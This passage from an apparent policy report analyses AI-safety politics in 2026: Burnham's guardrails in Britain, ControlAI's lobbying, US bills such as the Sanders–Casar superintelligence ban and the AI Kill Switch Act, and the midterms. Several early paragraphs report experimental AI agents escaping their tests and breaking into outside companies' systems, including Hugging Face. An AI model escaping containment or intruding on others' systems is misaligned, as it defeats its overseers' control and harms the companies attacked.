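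But a lot happened between July and November. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that experimental AI agents had escaped their tests and broken into outside companies' systems. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) presents the bill as following these incidents. The bill was introduced after them, but Sobel had already tabled NC12 in March. In September, two Anthropic researchers said publicly that AI could kill everyone. One of them resigned, saying that the leading companies were not acting responsibly.

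The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions forced some of its services offline in the week before Burnham gave evidence. He told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not yet identified who they were. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The attack made his appearance more urgent, but it cannot explain the clause of 19 October because it happened afterwards.

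The government's statements suggest that its position shifted over the summer. On 16 July, when a peer asked about AI legislation, the minister's reply in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) focused on a forthcoming bill to make regulation help economic growth. By 8 September the government was considering national security measures. Burnham told the Liaison Committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since he became prime minister in July.

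Burnham had also shown an early interest. He gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI safety minister, a seat at the Cabinet table, and Sobel's July article already mentioned that AI policy had moved up to the Cabinet. Sobel was sensible to press a prime minister who was already inclined to listen, but this makes the campaign's own effect harder to identify.

Ministers' accounts give little evidence that ControlAI influenced the government. Downing Street credited Burnham's warning to his conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to Hassabis and to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, two days earlier. The statement mentioned neither the letter from MPs and peers nor the campaign. Burnham had refused ControlAI's bill and had little reason to credit the group, so the omission is only weak evidence that it had no influence. The statement's naming of other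 sources is stronger evidence, because the institute's letter contains the judgement that Burnham repeated.

The wording also suggests that Burnham did not need ControlAI's texts to write his four guardrails. ControlAI writes about extinction, superintelligence and prohibition, while Burnham talked about human control, recursive self-improvement and guardrails. ControlAI's draft bill singles out automated AI research, the same danger that he stressed, but so did the institute. His call for independent checks resembles the recommendation for independent evaluators, testing and audits in an essay Amodei published in November. Burnham could also have taken that idea from the institute's existing work.

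The United States is only a rough comparison. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) noted that Trump, who had heard many of the same warnings, said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Events alone therefore did not force every government to respond as Burnham did. But the contrast cannot isolate the effect of a parliamentary campaign, because the two leaders differed in many other ways, including their view of the race with China, and ControlAI was also working with American legislators.

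The incidents, the institute's advice and Burnham's own interest are enough to explain why he spoke about losing control of AI. The campaign is more likely to have influenced his use of the G20, since it asked for that specifically and early. But Britain was already going to chair the group and would have needed a theme, and it had hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023. The campaign probably made the choice somewhat more likely by giving Burnham evidence that former ministers and members of several parties would welcome it.

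## Congress and other legislatures after the AI incidents of 2026

Unlike the British Parliament, Congress could regulate most of the leading AI companies directly. In the autumn of 2026 some of its members proposed a ban, others pressed for votes on milder bills, and 26 House members formed a caucus on AI safety. None of these efforts had changed the law by early December.

Their supporters mostly cited the same few incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then reported break-ins by their own models. The office of Senator Bernie Sanders cited all three companies, according to MeriTalk.

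The incidents did not produce most of the bills. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced theirs in 2025, and the House's main bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, dates from June 2026. But the incidents let the sponsors cite actual events, which made a stronger case than forecasts. The next prompt came in September, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that AI threatened human existence. Several new bipartisan efforts began within a week, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Congress is usually away in August, which may explain some of the delay after July.

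### The Sanders–Casar ban

Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

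Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar presented their bill to ban artificial superintelligence to reporters on 23 September, before it had a number (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced the bill that day, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, called it "forthcoming". The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard gives the most specific dates, reporting that Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

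The definition changed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sen. Bernie Sanders's office issued with the announcement, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The later release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also included any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government.

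The first wording, which would have banned systems that merely matched people, might have applied to a product already on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The revised wording is less likely to cover Astra, although a regulator would still have to decide which domains count and how to compare a machine with a person.

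The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify their own functions. ControlAI's draft for Sobel also regulates "precursors", and ControlAI's staff had been briefing congressional offices, so the two texts may have a common source. The shared word alone is weak evidence of that, because governments have long used it for the ingredients of chemical weapons.

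The bill's pause would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning an advanced system, or deploying one that was not yet public. The House bill sets the threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in Romney's and Hawley's bills. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year, review developers' plans and approve each advanced system before release. It could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

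The pause would end only when the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. This would give AI companies a strong reason to help get the department running, but they would not control the timetable. The pause would continue if a president left posts empty or the Senate refused to confirm a secretary. Trump would be unlikely to delay the department deliberately, since he wants faster development, but slow hiring could also prolong the pause.

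Under the bill, company decision-makers who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders's office compared to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other people could lose the right to work in the AI industry for ten years. The bill's "corporate death penalty" would let the government force a company to dissolve.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that might go extremely right or extremely wrong (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). The environmental group Food & Water Watch started a petition asking members of Congress to sponsor the bill (Food & Water Watch's *Congress*).

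ITIF, a technology think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would delay medical and scientific progress (ITIF, 2026). Casar answered such criticism by pointing out that the pause would not cover all AI. The Alliance for Secure AI shares the sponsors' concern about superintelligence and praised them, but wanted "a more measured approach". Its chief executive had already asked Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate a deal that each side could verify.

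A pause that binds only American companies might let Chinese ones overtake them. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the pause would begin with or without them. Sanders pointed out that Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Gorbachev despite their opposing politics. That precedent is a better argument for talks with China than for a pause that the United States starts alone. Reagan rejected even a freeze that would have bound both countries, and the treaty he signed required both to give up missiles.

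News reports name two other sponsors, Democrats Yassamin Ansari of Arizona and Ro Khanna of California, but no Republicans. Unless a Republican has joined, the bill's supporters are not a cross-party coalition in the usual sense, because Sanders is an independent who works with the Democrats. He attended a conference on AI in September alongside Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. But he and Casar wanted their bill to be a top priority for Democrats after the midterm elections (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*), which gave Republicans little reason to sign it in September. Both bills were still in committee in early November.

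### Pressing for a vote in September

Hawley and Blumenthal already had a bipartisan bill that would make developers submit their largest models for federal testing. Marsha Blackburn, who led the vote against the ban on state AI laws, became a cosponsor in March 2026. The bill had been waiting in the Commerce Committee since September 2025, and Blackburn chaired one of the committee's subcommittees. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that this might give her enough influence to get the bill considered. In June, Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed only one of the committee's 28 members as a cosponsor.

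In mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They argued that swarms of rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do to computer networks, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The same month, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up the AI oversight bills already before the House, according to ExecutiveGov. The request was modest, since members could support it without agreeing on which bill should pass.

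Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ended after Election Day. He told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Solender observed that cross-party lawmaking now happens mostly after crises, and gave the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws of 2021 and 2022 as examples. President Biden supported all of those laws, whereas Trump in September 2026 called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", so Republicans who wanted a law had to disagree openly with their own president weeks before an election.

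The bills also differed in what had to happen before the government could act.

| Bill | Known sponsors | What would trigger government action |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | An independent and Democrats | Training an advanced system during the pause, or developing superintelligence at any time |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Two Republicans and a Democrat | Releasing a system without taking part in federal tests |
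| FRONTIER Act | Republicans and Democrats | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A Democrat and a Republican | Certain catastrophic incidents caused by an AI system |

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the last two bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with support from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require independent audits and reports of AI incidents, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or use. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. This bill resembles the amendment Sobel proposed in Britain in March.

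The proposals with sponsors from both parties all let companies continue developing AI unless they skip a test or a danger appears. Only the Sanders–Casar bill would stop work on models that nobody had shown to be dangerous. Four bills are too few to prove that this difference kept Republicans from sponsoring it. They may also have been reluctant to join Sanders, who was one of their least likely allies, as Kennedy was during the nuclear freeze campaign.

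### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On 19 November, Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. Seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans. Smalley (2026) pointed out in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that this number was notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Beyer had also sponsored the 2023 bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons.

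The founders said the caucus would look for "targeted" measures to reduce risks, including catastrophic misuse and loss of control over advanced systems, without holding back American companies. Members apparently did not have to endorse a particular bill or statement, so joining commits a Republican to much less than sponsoring the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would.

The caucus's two main jobs are to improve and promote bipartisan bills and to respond quickly when an AI system goes wrong. Whitesides wanted it to be "a conduit" to the House floor, because he thought most other groups in the House either educated members or wrote legislation within one party (Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). After a failure, members would use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what had happened and advise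 Congress on what to do.

The second job could be especially useful because members depended heavily on the companies' own accounts after the Hugging Face attack. A group that could bring together developers, officials and independent experts might find disagreements before the House wrote a law. But unlike a committee, it could not use a subpoena to make a company attend or hand over records.

The caucus also plans to help members outside the relevant committees contribute to AI bills, much as MCPL's reports once helped members outside the Armed Services committees question the defence budget. It wants outside experts to advise it, but under House rules the members' own aides will have to run it. Whitesides, Beyer and Moran could disagree once they have to choose between bills.

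The caucus leans Democratic, with Republicans making up fewer than three in ten members, although Democrats then held slightly less than half the House. It is still more balanced between the parties than the known sponsors of the Sanders–Casar ban. The caucus was only two weeks old when Congress began its December business, and had so far reached named support, the second step of the outcome scale.

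### What the midterms changed

The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. From January 2027 they would be able to choose the committee chairs, decide which bills to consider and subpoena AI companies. Johnson would no longer be able to keep an AI bill off the House floor.

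Even a united Democratic party would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 needed to pass a bill in the Senate. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, the Democrats would then need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar and Hawley–Blumenthal bills would also have to reintroduce them in January, with new numbers and new lists of cosponsors.

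Some winning candidates had made AI a large part of their campaigns. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect for Michigan, wanted to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. William Lawrence won a House seat there after opposing local data centres and calling for a pause in AI development. Scott Wiener, who had written several of California's AI laws, proposed safety standards, independent checks and fines instead.

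In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. These results show political demand, but the exit poll combined two issues. A person who voted against a data centre because of noise or electricity prices may have had no opinion on superintelligence. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast". That answer is closer to the sponsors' concern, but it does not show which solutions respondents would accept.

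Democratic leaders had not decided who would write the law. Lieu privately proposed a temporary, bipartisan select committee that could consider AI as a whole, as McMahon's had considered atomic energy. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, did not rule it out in October, but some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their authority. Chuck Schumer kept the Senate leadership by beating Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. Schumer had not said whether he wanted one.

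A larger majority may also weaken the incentive for the parties to work together in the House. Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act after the election and considered moving it forward without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her version would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. These changes might unite more Democrats, but the bill could lose the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

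### Party politics and the White House

Trump objected mainly that limits on AI would end the United States' lead over China and hold back economic growth. At the United Nations in September he promised to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and dismissed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He told officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents because "artificial" made it sound fake.

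The Trump administration took some steps on AI safety that relied on companies' cooperation. A June executive order created a voluntary process for developers to show new models to the government before release, and in September Trump signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies that included internal and external auditors. Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing, so the Sanders–Casar bill, which would require it, conflicted with explicit policy. An audit or reporting law might instead build on something the companies had already promised.

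Republicans in Congress were divided. Johnson shared Trump's worry about innovation, while Hawley did not trust companies to judge their own systems. Moran and the other Republicans in the caucus could say they were protecting both security and the industry. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposals to slow development.

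The parties cooperated more easily on measures aimed at China. After a controversy over Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, both Johnson and Jeffries supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Some supporters wanted the limits to help America win the race to build advanced AI, while Sanders wanted to stop that race. Support for the limits therefore does not reliably predict how the same members would vote on a ban.

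AI was becoming more partisan at the end of 2026, but unevenly. The strongest signs were that the ban had no reported Republican sponsor and that Trump listed warnings about AI alongside his own impeachments as hoaxes. His supporters may come to see concern about extinction as a Democratic position. But the founders of the new caucus cited midterm polling in which 43 per cent of voters trusted neither party to manage AI. Politicians who think voters have not taken sides can still compete for voters on the issue, as British parties did over climate change in 2006.

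Campaigners outside Congress were also divided over how much to ask for. In early December the group Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze and costing at least a million dollars. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, expected Republican resistance to "break dramatically". Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, saw "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress, partly because states had begun passing their own laws. Audits seem more likely than a halt to attract the four Republican senators, but even supporters of federal standards had not agreed on whether those standards should override state laws.

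### Canada and Germany

ControlAI used its British method in several other countries. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, according to lgonza and a co-author. That is about 11 a month, roughly three times the British rate per staff member. If all 100 sat in the federal Parliament, they would make up more than a fifth of its members.

lgonza and the co-author, who both have ties to ControlAI, say the Canadian meetings led to "multiple hearings" on the risks of superintelligence. A hearing is formal scrutiny, the third step on the outcome scale, and leaves a public record, so it is better evidence than a count of meetings. But committees choose their own subjects, and AI was already prominent in the news. An account from a committee member of why the hearings took place would help to show how much the briefings mattered. By the spring of 2026 ControlAI had also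 started a Canadian campaign to prohibit superintelligence.

Its American operation was slower to reach legislators themselves, partly because members of Congress depend on their aides to recommend which bills to support. Over a similar period, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members and aides in more than 90 offices.

That spring, ControlAI was also in the early stages of meeting legislators in Germany. Its German statement asks for a prohibition, so a signature on it would be clearer evidence of support for a ban than a signature on the British statement. But German legislators may be harder to recruit individually, because many owe their seats to party lists. Friends of the Earth had met the same obstacle elsewhere in Europe.
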